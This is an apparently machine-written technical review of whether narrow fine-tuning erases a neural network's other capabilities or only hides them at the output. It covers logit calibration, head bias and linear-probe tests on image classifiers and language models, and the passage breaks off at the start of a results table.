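# Does narrow fine-tuning erase a model's other capabilities or only hide them at the output?

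## What it means for a capability to be hidden or erased

Narrow fine-tuning is further training of a neural network on data that cover only part of what the network could already do. It is the standard way to fit a general model to a particular job, but a well-known side effect is that the model often stops showing abilities that the new data left out. In some cases the ability is hidden, meaning it survives inside the network but no longer reaches the output, and in others it is erased, meaning the new training has destroyed it. Both can produce the same wrong answers, so telling them apart takes an experiment.

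An image classifier gives the simplest case. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, started with a network that could sort pictures into 65 classes of object. They fine-tuned it on pictures in a new visual style, using only 30 of the classes. On those 30, accuracy in the new style rose from 61.8% to 88.3%. On the 35 classes absent from the fine-tuning data, it fell from 65.5% to 22.4%. The network now labelled most pictures from the absent classes as one of the 30. These results alone don't show what the fine-tuning had damaged.

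### Backbone and head

A classifier of this sort has two parts. The backbone is everything except the last layer, and it turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), the features. The head is the last layer. It holds one list of weights w_c for each class c, and it scores the class by multiplying weights and features entry by entry and adding up the results. That score is the class's logit. The model's answer is the class with the highest logit:

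predicted class = argmax over c of w_c · f(x)

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. This keeps the logits in the same order, so it does not change the model's answer. It matters in training because the probabilities must add up to one, so a step that raises the right class pushes the others down. In the fine-tuning above, none of the 35 absent classes was ever the right answer, so training could only push their logits down.

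Suppose a model gives a picture of a kettle a logit of 6 for "kettle", 3 for "fan" and 4 for "mug", and is then fine-tuned on data that include mugs but no kettles or fans. If fine-tuning lowers the logit of every absent class by 3, "kettle" drops to 3 and "fan" to 0, so the model predicts "mug". "Kettle" still scores higher than "fan", and adding the 3 back makes the model predict "kettle" again. This is head bias, a shift of the logits toward recently trained classes whatever the input. If the backbone has instead stopped producing features that distinguish kettles from fans, the model may well predict "mug" here too, but adding a constant to the absent classes' logits won't restore the distinction. Mai and colleagues found mostly head bias. They added a constant, tuned on the test data, to every absent class's logit, and this brought absent-class accuracy back to 66.9%.

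Similar problems have a longer history in class-incremental learning, where classes arrive in batches and the model must choose among all the classes seen so far without being told which batch an input belongs to. A model that simply trains on each new batch suffers catastrophic forgetting, a drastic drop in performance on the earlier ones. The term refers only to this drop, whatever happened inside the network. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists four causes. First, new training changes weights that the old classes depended on. Second, the changed weights alter the network's activations. Third, logits learned at different times may not be comparable, and the model tends to favor the latest classes, which is head bias again. Fourth, classes from different batches never appear together in training, so the network may never learn what separates them.

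With that last cause, the network never had the ability, so it didn't really forget it. Narrow fine-tuning avoids this problem, which makes hidden abilities easier to study. The network in the opening case, for example, had learned all 65 classes together before fine-tuning.

### Three states of a missing ability

Fine-tuning can damage a capability in three ways. It can bias the output head while leaving the features intact. It can change the features so that the old head no longer fits them, though a new head trained on them could still separate the old classes. Or it can change the features so much that they no longer distinguish the old classes at all.

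Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, give this a geometric form. They assume that a layer encodes each pattern it detects, "yellow" for instance, as a direction φ in the space of its activations. Later layers recover the pattern by reading along a matching direction. If training rotates φ and the later layers do not follow, they pick up a wrong or weaker signal, but realigning them fixes it. The worse case is a rotation that brings φ closer to the directions of other patterns. They measure the room a pattern has to itself by its allocated capacity:

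C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²

A pattern at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two patterns of equal strength that point the same way, with no others overlapping them, have a capacity of ½ each, and no later layer can distinguish them. A pattern also loses capacity when its strength falls relative to others that overlap it, and at zero strength the layer no longer encodes it. Since capacity can take any value between 0 and 1, a pattern can be partly lost. One network can have a biased head for one class and also have partly lost its information about another.

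A network can lose an ability even if the underlying information is still present. The picture of the kettle contains everything needed to identify a kettle, and the activations of a network that never learned the class might too, in some scrambled form. A trained backbone puts that information into a form that a simple classifier can use, and losing the ability means losing that form. It therefore makes sense to compare the fine-tuned network with a similar one that never had the ability.

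In this report, a hidden capability is one that the model no longer shows but that returns without anyone teaching it again. An erased capability is one that takes about as much training to restore as a comparable model that never had it would need to learn it. Between these is a wide range of cases where relearning is faster than learning from scratch but still takes considerable training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adding a vector to the activations) brings it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. This distinction is too coarse for the question here because it treats an ability that ten examples would restore the same as one that needs a full course of training.

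### Why the score cannot settle it

The three states can all produce the same drop in accuracy. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a series of text classification tasks, then froze the backbone and retrained only the head to see how much accuracy returned. After plain sequential fine-tuning, average accuracy across the tasks was 11.1%. Retraining the head raised it to 74.7%, compared with 96.4% for models trained on all the tasks jointly. The new head therefore closed about three quarters of the gap, leaving about 22 points. For three methods that use replay (mixing old examples into later training) or distillation (training a model to match an earlier model's outputs), a new head closed 96–99% of the gap.

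Individual datasets differ even more than the averages do. On TACRED, a test of extracting relations from sentences, retraining the head after plain fine-tuning recovered almost all of the missing accuracy. On FewRel, another test of the same skill, about 44 points were still missing. The original accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. Because the head is retrained on each old task before being scored on it, the results measure what a better head could extract from the features, which is more than a working system would achieve.

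Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) compare the two measurements in *Heads collapse, features stay*. Let A(i, j) be accuracy on task j after training session i. Shallow forgetting is A(i, j) − A(j, j), the change in accuracy at the model's own output. Deep forgetting is the same difference calculated with the accuracy of a linear probe, a new linear classifier fitted to the frozen features. A large drop in output accuracy with little drop in probe accuracy is evidence against erasure. It does not show whether the features moved, because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a probe can succeed equally well on features that did.

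Whether a capability is hidden or erased can also change during fine-tuning. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a small language model facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it only on facts about new people. Recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training went on, and then slowly declined. Fine-tuning never repeated those facts, so whatever came back must have survived the collapse. The paper traces the collapse to a shift that moved all the old representations in the same direction, and the later decline to changes that built up fact by fact. An early test and a much later one could therefore give the same score, even though the facts were mostly hidden at first and partly erased later. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a related lag for the rules of an artificial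 grammar. The model soon stopped using the rules that the fine-tuning data left out, but its internal representation of them changed only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

### What changes with language models

A language model's head works like a classifier's, but with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of one for each class. Arithmetic and commonsense reasoning share one vocabulary, so neither has its own logits the way an absent class does. Adding a constant to a fixed set of logits therefore won't restore either capability.

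The fault can also lie much earlier in the network. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a model as answering an input x in two steps. It infers which task θ the input calls for, with probability P(θ | x), and then performs that task to produce an answer y, with probability P(y | x, θ). Fine-tuning could harm either step. To find out which, they computed a "function vector" for each task by summing the average outputs of the ten attention heads that mattered most for it. Attention heads, which are unrelated to a classifier's head, move information between positions in the text. They then subtracted the vector of the most recently trained task from the activations of a chosen layer while the model worked on an older task. In one case this raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense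 sentence completion, from 39.5 to 49.1.

The intervention improved the score without changing any weights, so at least the recovered part of the ability was hidden. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly distorts how the model infers the task and leaves the functions for doing it in place. The evidence shows that this is part of the effect, but gives weaker support for it being most of the effect. Even the improved score is below the starting scores of all four models in the experiments, the lowest of which was 57.9, and the intervention doesn't show what accounts for the remaining gap.

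"Readout" can mean strictly the head, or more loosely any later computation that uses the features, which is how Masip and colleagues treat it. The difference affects how to interpret a failed probe. If a middle layer selects the wrong task, the computation that would have produced the answer never runs, and the last layer's features don't contain the answer. A probe on those features would suggest erasure even though the weights that compute the answer were intact. A failed probe on the final features is decent evidence of loss in an image classifier but much weaker evidence in a language model.

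*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) expresses the same idea by describing task performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge, where alignment means applying existing knowledge to the task at hand. The sum is a useful reminder that a low score can come from poor alignment or missing knowledge, but it does not hold as arithmetic, because a model with all of the knowledge and no alignment may score zero.

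### Decodable and usable

Even if a trained probe can extract the information from the model's activations, the model itself may not be able to use it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information a model has from the information it uses, although it did not study fine-tuning. Let V be the correct answer, H the model's internal state and Y its output. The available information is the mutual information I(V; H), which measures how much the state reveals about the answer. The used information is I(V; Y). In the paper's test, a prompt assigned a word to a label, continued with filler text that included a competing assignment, and then asked for the original word. On trials where one small model picked the wrong word, a linear probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. In fine-tuning,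 hiding an ability lowers only I(V; Y), while erasing it also lowers I(V; H).

However, some available information may never have had a path to the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that networks can encode a property incidentally, so a successful probe cannot show that the model needs it. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), for example, probes could decode a speaker's emotion from directions in the activations that the model's answer did not draw on, and replacing those directions almost never changed the answer.

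Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether tiny transformers use the information that probes can decode from them. The models predicted closing brackets in nested sequences, a task for which the right computation is fully known. Probes could read off the nesting depth and the distance between two brackets, yet deleting the directions that encoded these quantities barely affected accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about 1. Further interventions suggested that depth and distance help to form that link, so the model may still use them. Even so, a successful probe is weaker evidence that fine-tuning hid an ability than the model performing it again.

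Psychologists drew a similar distinction decades earlier. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, separated memories available in storage from those accessible at the moment of recall, and noted a parallel distinction by Melton in 1963. They read categorized word lists to 929 high-school students and gave half of them the category names at the test. On the list with 48 words in 48 categories, the cued students recalled 126% more words. Two features of the design also apply to neural networks. Both groups were treated identically until the test began, so the cue could not have changed what they had stored. The researchers also checked how many extra words students could have got by guessing from the category names, and found far too few to explain the difference. The same check is useful when a prompt or a retrained head seems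 to recover a capability, since the prompt or head may itself supply the answer.

### Why the difference matters

The distinction matters partly because it determines how much work it takes to recover the lost classes. If fine-tuning only biased the classification head, a correction to the logits can restore them without changing the backbone. Recovering destroyed features requires finding old data and training again.

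Another question is what a bad test score proves. Elicitation is any attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a testing configuration unless it includes the elicitation used. For dangerous abilities, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because other people may elicit more. It asks developers to publish their test conditions along with the results. It also asks those who plan to publish a model's weights to do their elicitation testing first, since they will have no control over the model afterwards.

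## Correcting the output scores of classifiers

The most direct test for head bias is to freeze a fine-tuned classifier, adjust only its logits, and measure whether accuracy recovers on the classes absent from fine-tuning. Because the features don't change, any recovered accuracy must come from information they still held. How well this works depends on whether the adjustment matches the way fine-tuning distorted the logits. We can predict that distortion fairly well from how training updates the classifier.

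### How training lowers the absent classes

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that softmax gives to the right class y. Each training step moves the weights a little way against the gradient of this loss. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning*, write out the gradient for the head. A class's weights w_c affect the loss only through its logit w_c · f(x), which gives

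∂L/∂w_c = (p_c − 1[c = y]) f(x)

Here 1[c = y] is 1 if c is the right class and 0 otherwise. For the right class the bracket is negative, so the step adds a multiple of f(x) to the weights. For every other class it is positive, so the step subtracts one. An absent class is never the right answer during fine-tuning, so every example changes its weights in the same way:

w_c ← w_c − η p_c f(x)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

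If the features stay fixed, the step changes the absent class's logit for any other image x′ by −η p_c f(x) · f(x′). Many image networks end their backbone with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so f(x) and f(x′) have no negative entries and their dot product can't be negative. The absent class's logit therefore falls or stays the same for every image, including images of that class.

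Each training example also moves the weights of all absent classes in the same direction, −f(x), and only the multiplier p_c differs. If the multipliers were equal, the differences between the absent classes' logits would never change, and the model would rank those classes as before. In practice, p_c is larger for classes that resemble the training image, so fine-tuning on mugs probably lowers the logit for "kettle" more than the logit for "fan", and the ranking stays only approximately the same.

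Mai and colleagues tested how close this approximation is. In their fine-tuned networks, the weights of the absent classes had moved in nearly the same direction as one another, while the weights of the fine-tuning classes had moved in quite different directions. They also scored how well fine-tuning preserved the pattern of similarities among the class weights, with 1 meaning no change. On Office-Home, the 65-class dataset in this report's opening case, the score was 0.998 for the absent classes and 0.979 for the fine-tuning classes.

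The ReLU argument doesn't apply to every network. Vision transformers usually produce features with negative entries, and Mai and colleagues found a smaller drop in the one they tested. After fine-tuning on half the classes in a sketch dataset, accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.4% to 5.3% in a ResNet-50, which ends in a ReLU, but only from 21.9% to 19.3% in the transformer. The two networks differ in many other ways, so this only hints that the sign of the features matters.

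A class-incremental learning experiment by Masana and colleagues gives the derivation some further support. They compared the usual loss with one whose softmax covers only the classes in the current batch. This restricted loss leaves out the old classes' logits, so it doesn't push their weights down. It led to much less forgetting when the learner had no stored examples of old classes. But it also changes the gradient that reaches the backbone, so the head may not account for the whole benefit.

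Replay makes the old classes the right answer some of the time, which weakens the downward push on their weights. But Liang and colleagues point out that new examples far outnumber old ones, so those weights still fall overall. In their experiment with 5,000 stored images, the new classes had larger average weights and logits than the old ones, and the gap widened as more batches arrived.

Although the push on an absent class shrinks as p_c approaches zero, the logits as a whole can keep changing during fine-tuning. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) found this in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Its logits kept moving away from those of the original model even as its accuracy on the training classes levelled off. On classes outside the training data, accuracy changed only gradually while the logits and the errors in the model's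 stated confidence both grew. A correction that fits one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a later one with almost the same accuracy.

### Rescaling the new classes

The first of these corrections came from class-incremental learning. In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, in five successive batches of 20 classes. They used distillation and 2,000 stored images to help it retain the earlier classes. After the last batch, its accuracy over all 100 classes was 40.3%, and it labelled many images from earlier classes as one of the newest 20.

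They then froze the backbone and retrained only the last layer on all the training images from every class, which raised accuracy to 60.9%. About 20 points of the loss therefore came from the last layer, and the backbone's features could still support much better classification than the network had been giving. Kim and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on language models.

A network trained on all the classes together did better still, and Wu and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to bias in the feature layers. The gap was probably around nine points, since *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reports 70.1% for joint training on the same split with a network of the same depth. The experiment doesn't quite show that all of this gap is damage, because the network may never have learned to separate some classes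 from different batches.

Retraining the layer on all the old data defeats the purpose of incremental learning, so Wu and colleagues looked for a correction that needs very little. They left the old classes' logits alone and gave all the new classes the same linear adjustment:

corrected logit = α × logit + β

They fitted α and β on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images per class, keeping the rest of the network frozen. This raised accuracy to 56.7%, and the gain was about four fifths of that from retraining the whole layer. Because α and β are just two numbers shared by the 20 new classes, they can't hold any information about what the 80 old classes look like. The network must already have been able to recognize the old classes.

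The held-out images matter because a network fits its few stored training images so closely that they don't reliably show how it treats old classes in general. But holding out images leaves fewer for training the features. Wu and colleagues got the highest accuracy when they held out a tenth of the stored images, and accuracy fell to 51.2% when they held out four tenths. The correction also worked less well on larger problems. On ImageNet, a bigger photograph collection, the final model fell 10.5 points short of joint training with 100 classes and 16.0 points short with 1,000.

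Zhao and colleagues get by without any held-out images. They noticed that after each batch, the head's weight vectors for new classes were much longer than those for old ones, although the vectors had been about equal after the first batch. Their method, weight alignment, multiplies every new class's logit by

mean length of the old weight vectors / mean length of the new ones

On the same CIFAR-100 split, this raised final accuracy from 43.3% to 50.8% for a network trained with replay alone, and from 42.9% to 59.2% for one that also used distillation.

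Before alignment, distillation appeared not to help (42.9% against 43.3%). Of 8,000 test images from old classes, the network without distillation got 5,360 wrong, labelling 4,027 of those as new classes. Distillation reduced the confusions among old classes from 1,333 to 1,012 but increased the number of old images labelled as new to 4,314. The network had become better at telling old classes apart, but the head's bias toward new classes kept this improvement from showing in raw accuracy, which can also hide a surviving ability.

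Later work mostly refines how much to correct and what information to base the correction on. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) handles batches of varying size. When only a few new classes arrive, their average weight length is a noisy estimate and full alignment can overcorrect, so the method aligns the weights only partially. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025) retrains the head on simulated features, made by shifting and rescaling the features of current images to match the stored mean and spread of a missing class. The stored statistics have to stay valid, so the method freezes each feature extractor after training it, and therefore avoids damage to the features more than it tests for it.

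### One constant for all the absent classes

Stored images and distillation protect the features as well as the head, so the results above don't show what happens when fine-tuning gets no help from the old classes. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied that case in *Holistic Transfer*. In one example, they took six pairs of fungi, each with one toxic and one non-toxic species, and fine-tuned CLIP on only the non-toxic ones. Its accuracy on those rose from 23.3% to 63.3%, but the share of toxic fungi it misclassified as non-toxic rose from 46.7% to 96.7%.

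Tu and colleagues treated the drop in accuracy on absent classes as forgetting and changed the training to prevent it. They repeatedly trained copies of the model with a few of the fine-tuning classes left out and averaged the results, hoping to cancel the biases toward particular classes while keeping the adaptation to the new image style. Combined with a frozen head and two penalties, this kept absent-class accuracy on Office-Home at 66.5%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

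Mai and colleagues, an overlapping group, asked instead what ordinary fine-tuning had broken. They split the softmax probability of an absent class c into two factors:

P(c | x) = P(absent | x) × P(c | absent, x)

The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to any absent class, and the second is the probability of c given that it does. A model can get either one wrong. In terms of the logits z, the first is the sum of exp(z) over the absent classes divided by the same sum over all classes, and the second is exp(z_c) divided by the sum over the absent classes.

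We can test the second factor by letting the model choose only among the absent classes. Averaged over the six pairs of image styles in Office-Home, its accuracy was then 71.5% before fine-tuning and 73.7% after. When the model could choose among all classes, fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the absent ones by more than 40 points. The fine-tuned model could still tell the absent classes apart but had almost stopped predicting them.

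If that is the whole problem, adding the same constant γ to every absent class's logit should fix it. Suppose a model was fine-tuned on chairs and desks but not on lamps or clocks, and it gives a picture of a lamp these logits: chair 5, desk 4, lamp 2.5 and clock 1.5. It predicts "chair". After softmax, the two absent classes have a combined probability of only 8%, but lamp has 73% of that. Adding γ = 3 raises lamp to 5.5 and clock to 4.5, so the model predicts "lamp". The absent classes now have a combined probability of 62%, and lamp still has 73% of it, because adding the same constant to both logits doesn't change the second factor.

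If the logits were 1.5 for lamp and 2 for clock, no value of γ would correct the answer. Clock would stay half a point ahead of lamp, so a large enough γ would only change the answer from "chair" to "clock".

Adding the constant can also cause new errors. A picture of a chair might have logits of 6 for chair and 3.5 for lamp. With γ = 3, the lamp logit rises to 6.5, and the model misclassifies a picture it used to get right. No single γ works for both pictures, because the lamp picture needs a value above 2.5 and the chair picture needs one below 2.5.

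Mai and colleagues ran the test on three groups of datasets. The first is Office-Home. The second consists of two variants of ImageNet, artistic renderings of 200 classes (ImageNet-R) and sketches of 1,000 (ImageNet-S), for which they used a network trained on ordinary photographs. The third is VTAB, a collection of varied image tasks, for which they used CLIP. In each case, about half the classes were absent from fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the fine-tuning classes (FT) and the absent ones, with the model always choosing among all classes.

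| | ImageNet-R/S, FT | ImageNet-R/S, absent | VTAB, FT | VTAB, absent | Office-Home, FT | Office-Home, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 | 3.5 | 86.4 | 39.1 | 88.3 | 22.4 |
| With γ from the logit gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 85.3 | 48.2 | 87.7 | 44.9 |
| With γ from pseudo cross-validation | 60.1 | 54.0 | 47.1 | 67.8 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
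| With γ chosen on test data | 73.6 | 47.6 | 75.6 | 62.8 | 79.1 | 66.9 |
| Oracle: fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 82.9 |

When the constant γ is chosen on the test data, absent-class accuracy ends up higher than it was before fine-tuning in all three groups. On the ImageNet variants, it falls from 23.8% to 3.5% after fine-tuning, then rises to 47.6% with the constant. This is strong evidence that the ability survived, because the constant is the same number for as many as 500 absent classes and contains no information about which of them a picture shows.

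Results with this value of γ overstate how well the repair would work in use, because the test data used to choose it include labelled pictures of the absent classes. Mai and colleagues call it an upper bound for calibration. They also tried two ways to estimate γ from the fine-tuning data alone. One measures the average gap between the logits of the wrong fine-tuning classes and those of the absent classes. The other, pseudo cross-validation, splits the fine-tuning classes in two, fine-tunes on one part as if the rest were absent, and picks the γ that balances accuracy on the two parts.

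Neither method reliably finds a suitable constant. The logit gap gives too small a constant and recovers about half of the lost absent-class accuracy on Office-Home. Pseudo cross-validation does nearly as well there as choosing the constant on the test data, but on VTAB it makes the constant so large that accuracy on the fine-tuning classes falls from 86.4% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy on VTAB is then 57.4%, lower than without correction (62.8%) and slightly lower than before fine-tuning (58.3%).

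To compare methods without relying on one choice of γ, one can vary γ over its whole range, plot accuracy on the two groups of classes against each other and take the area under the curve. On Office-Home, the area was 0.499 before fine-tuning, 0.618 with Tu and colleagues' method and 0.632 with ordinary fine-tuning. On the ImageNet variants, the areas were 0.083, 0.317 and 0.439, respectively. So ordinary fine-tuning gave a better trade-off on average than the method designed to protect the absent classes.

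Correction lowers accuracy on the fine-tuning classes by 7.7 points on the ImageNet variants and 9.2 on Office-Home, with γ chosen on test data. Part of the lost accuracy came from an easier task, because the uncorrected model almost never predicts an absent class and so in effect chooses among half as many labels. The oracle, a model fine-tuned on examples of every class, reaches only 72.4% and 81.2% on these same classes, close to the corrected models' 73.6% and 79.1%.

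The corrected models still score below the oracle on the absent classes, by 22 points on the ImageNet variants and 16 on Office-Home. The oracle was trained on labelled pictures of those classes in the new style, so it learned things about them that the original model had not learned, and the gap therefore doesn't measure how much fine-tuning erased.

### Whether the features really survived

Choosing among the absent classes still uses the old head, so Mai and colleagues tested the features alone with a nearest-class-mean classifier. It averages the features of some labelled pictures from each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the closest average. On the ImageNet variants, its accuracy on absent classes rose from 32.5% with the original features to 50.5% with the fine-tuned ones. On Office-Home it rose from 73.7% to 75.8%. These results are consistent with the other evidence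 that the features had not got worse on average. Because the method needs labelled examples of the absent classes, it works as a measurement and not as a repair.

Adding the same constant to every absent class's score doesn't change which absent class scores highest, so it can't raise absent-class accuracy above what the model achieves when it chooses among absent classes only. For the ResNet-50, Mai and colleagues report 37.9% on ImageNet-R and 55.2% on ImageNet-S for that restricted test, but corrected accuracies of 47.6% and 54.0%. The two ImageNet-R figures conflict, so at least one of them must be wrong. The averages for Office-Home and VTAB have no such conflict, so they are safer evidence of the size of the recovery.

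A larger difficulty is that fine-tuning both left out half the classes and changed the style of the pictures. The original ImageNet network was poor at sketches, so when its accuracy on the absent classes doubles, most of the gain must come from adapting to drawings. That gain could hide some real loss. Mai and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models kept their performance in the original style, which would show more directly whether a network that learned kettles from photographs still recognizes a photograph of a kettle.

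They do offer an explanation of why the absent classes improve. For a simple backbone that multiplies the input x by a matrix, a training step on N images x_i changes the features of x by

−(η/N) Σ_i g_i (x_i · x)

where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of x_i. The features of a picture therefore move mostly with those of the training pictures that resemble it. If drawing changes a kettle in much the same way as it changes a mug, learning to read drawn mugs will help with drawn kettles.

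On this account, absent classes that look nothing like the fine-tuning classes should benefit less, and the experiments support this. When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on a coherent group of sketches, such as the 118 classes of dogs, the gains were smaller than when they used a random half of the classes. The gains were also smaller with very few fine-tuning classes, especially on Office-Home.

The averages also hide some losses. Within VTAB, nearest-class-mean accuracy on the absent classes of a flower dataset fell from 92.1% to 88.5%. On a texture dataset, the old head became slightly worse at telling the absent classes apart, with accuracy among them falling from 53.9% to 50.7%.

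The clearest exception is iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife camera pictures. The fine-tuning data came from the first period at a new location and the test data from a later one, so the species and the conditions both changed. Absent-class accuracy fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. Accuracy also fell when the model chose only among the absent classes, from 33.9% to 27.3%, and the area under the trade-off curve shrank, so adding a constant to the absent-class scores can recover only part of the lost accuracy. But nearest-class-mean accuracy on the absent classes barely changed, from 32.0% to 31.8%. Together, these results suggest that the features still separate the classes but no longer fit the old head.

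The results also depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Mai and colleagues compared six optimizers on Office-Home at several learning rates. Plain stochastic gradient descent, used for the results above, gave a good trade-off curve at every setting. Adam and other optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight did so only when the learning rate was small enough, and poor settings noticeably reduced the area under the curve. The curve already covers every value of γ, so changing γ cannot recover the lost area. Adam and its variants are the usual choice for training transformers, so the favourable result may not carry over to a typical fine-tuning run unless the settings are chosen carefully.

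### Where the bias ends up

Weight alignment would not have solved the problem here. Mai and colleagues found that the fine-tuning classes' weight vectors had grown longer than those of the absent classes, as Zhao and colleagues would expect. But giving all the vectors the same length raised absent-class accuracy only from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home, and from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet variants. Judging from the gradient, this is probably because subtracting multiples of f(x) from a weight vector also turns it away from the directions in which features typically lie, which lowers the logit even if the vector's length stays the same.

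Another idea is to freeze the head during fine-tuning so that it can't become biased. Tu and colleagues considered this necessary, and in their experiments it raised absent-class accuracy on Office-Home from 22.4% to 43.4%. They had also seen the features collapse into fewer dimensions during fine-tuning and thought this would harm the absent classes.

Mai and colleagues found that freezing the head made the features worse. Nearest-class-mean accuracy on Office-Home's absent classes was 69.5% with a frozen head, compared with 75.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.7% before fine-tuning. On the ImageNet variants, it was 36.3% with a frozen head and 50.5% with a trainable one. Freezing the head also worsened the trade-off curves. The two groups' results are compatible but support opposite advice. Freezing the head gives better accuracy if the logits won't be corrected afterwards, but ordinary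 fine-tuning is preferable if they will be, because it produces better features.

The likely reason is that the loss rewards lower absent-class logits however the network achieves them. Its gradient with respect to the features is

∂L/∂f(x) = Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y

The sum runs over all classes, so a training step moves an image's features away from the weight vectors of the absent classes. If the head can change, it soon lowers the probabilities of those classes itself, which reduces the pressure on the backbone, but if the head is fixed, only the backbone can lower them. Mai and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2019. When they forced all the weight vectors to have the same length throughout training, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 46.0%, compared with 59.2% when they trained normally and aligned the weights at the end. They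 point out that bias in the features is harder to correct because all the classes share them.

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Experience Replay*, hold that even in ordinary training the bias belongs to the whole model rather than mainly to the head, and say that simply zeroing the final layer does not help. They did not test the head and the rest of the model separately, and they still adopted Wu and colleagues' two-parameter correction. With 200 stored images, the correction raised accuracy from 44.8% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and from 13.9% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100. Joint training reached 92.1% and 70.7%, respectively.

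These gains are small compared with what was missing, which fits the view that most of the problem was outside the head, but there are other explanations. Buzzega and colleagues fitted the correction on the same stored images that they used for training, which Wu and colleagues had avoided. The networks of Buzzega and colleagues were also trained from scratch on a few classes at a time, whereas those of Mai and colleagues had learned all the classes together before fine-tuning. A constant can restore an ordering of the absent classes only if the network had already learned a good one.

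Buzzega and colleagues also found that using the same correction for all the old classes is not always enough. In networks trained without stored images, the bias differed from one earlier batch to another, so adjusting only the latest batch left the rest unbalanced. Giving each batch its own constant evened out the predictions and improved accuracy. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned only once, so all their absent classes had gone without examples for equally long. A model fine-tuned several times on different subsets would probably need several constants, and a test with just one could make its hidden classes look erased.

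## Fitting a new readout to frozen features

Adding a constant to the absent classes' logits works only if the old head still fits the features. For the wildlife classifier that Mai and colleagues tested, a constant could recover only part of the lost accuracy, although the features still separated the species about as well as before. A more general test is to discard the old head, freeze the fine-tuned backbone, train a new head on labelled examples of the old task and measure how much accuracy returns. This test can find abilities that a constant would miss, but it is harder to interpret because the examples may teach the new head something the network had lost or never knew.

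### How a linear probe measures forgetting

The usual new head is a linear probe, which has the same form as a classifier's own head. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) save one copy of the network before the new training and another after it. They run the old task's training images through each frozen backbone and train a separate probe on each copy's features. Then they test both probes on held-out images from the old task. Deep forgetting is the probe accuracy before the new training minus the probe accuracy after it, so a positive value here means a loss.

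Each copy gets its own probe because features can move without losing information. Davari and colleagues give the example of a network whose features only change places. Suppose a picture of a kettle has features (3, 1) and a picture of a mug has (1, 3), and the head uses the first number as the logit for "kettle" and the second as the logit for "mug". If later training swaps the two numbers, the head gets both pictures wrong, and adding a constant to either logit can't fix both. A new head with its weights swapped gets both right.

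The same is true of any linear change that can be undone. If training turns every feature vector f into Mf, where M is an invertible matrix, a head with weights WM⁻¹ produces the original logits, since WM⁻¹Mf = Wf. The best linear probe therefore scores the same on both copies, however far the features have moved. But if training replaces the two numbers with their sum, both pictures have the single feature 4, and no head can tell them apart.

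The drawback of this flexibility is that a probe can learn much more from its data than a constant can. A ten-class head on 512 features has 5,120 weights.

### Early tests on image classifiers

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained three kinds of image network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Each group of classes had its own head, and training on the second group left the first head unchanged. Because old and new classes never competed in the same softmax, the drop in performance on the first group had to come from changes in the backbone, not from head bias.

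They then trained a linear model to recognize the first five classes from activations throughout the network. As a control, they did the same with untrained networks. A network produces more activations than a CIFAR-10 image has pixels, and representing an image with that many numbers might by itself make the classes easy to separate. The table gives percent accuracy on the first five classes.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
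|---|---|---|---|
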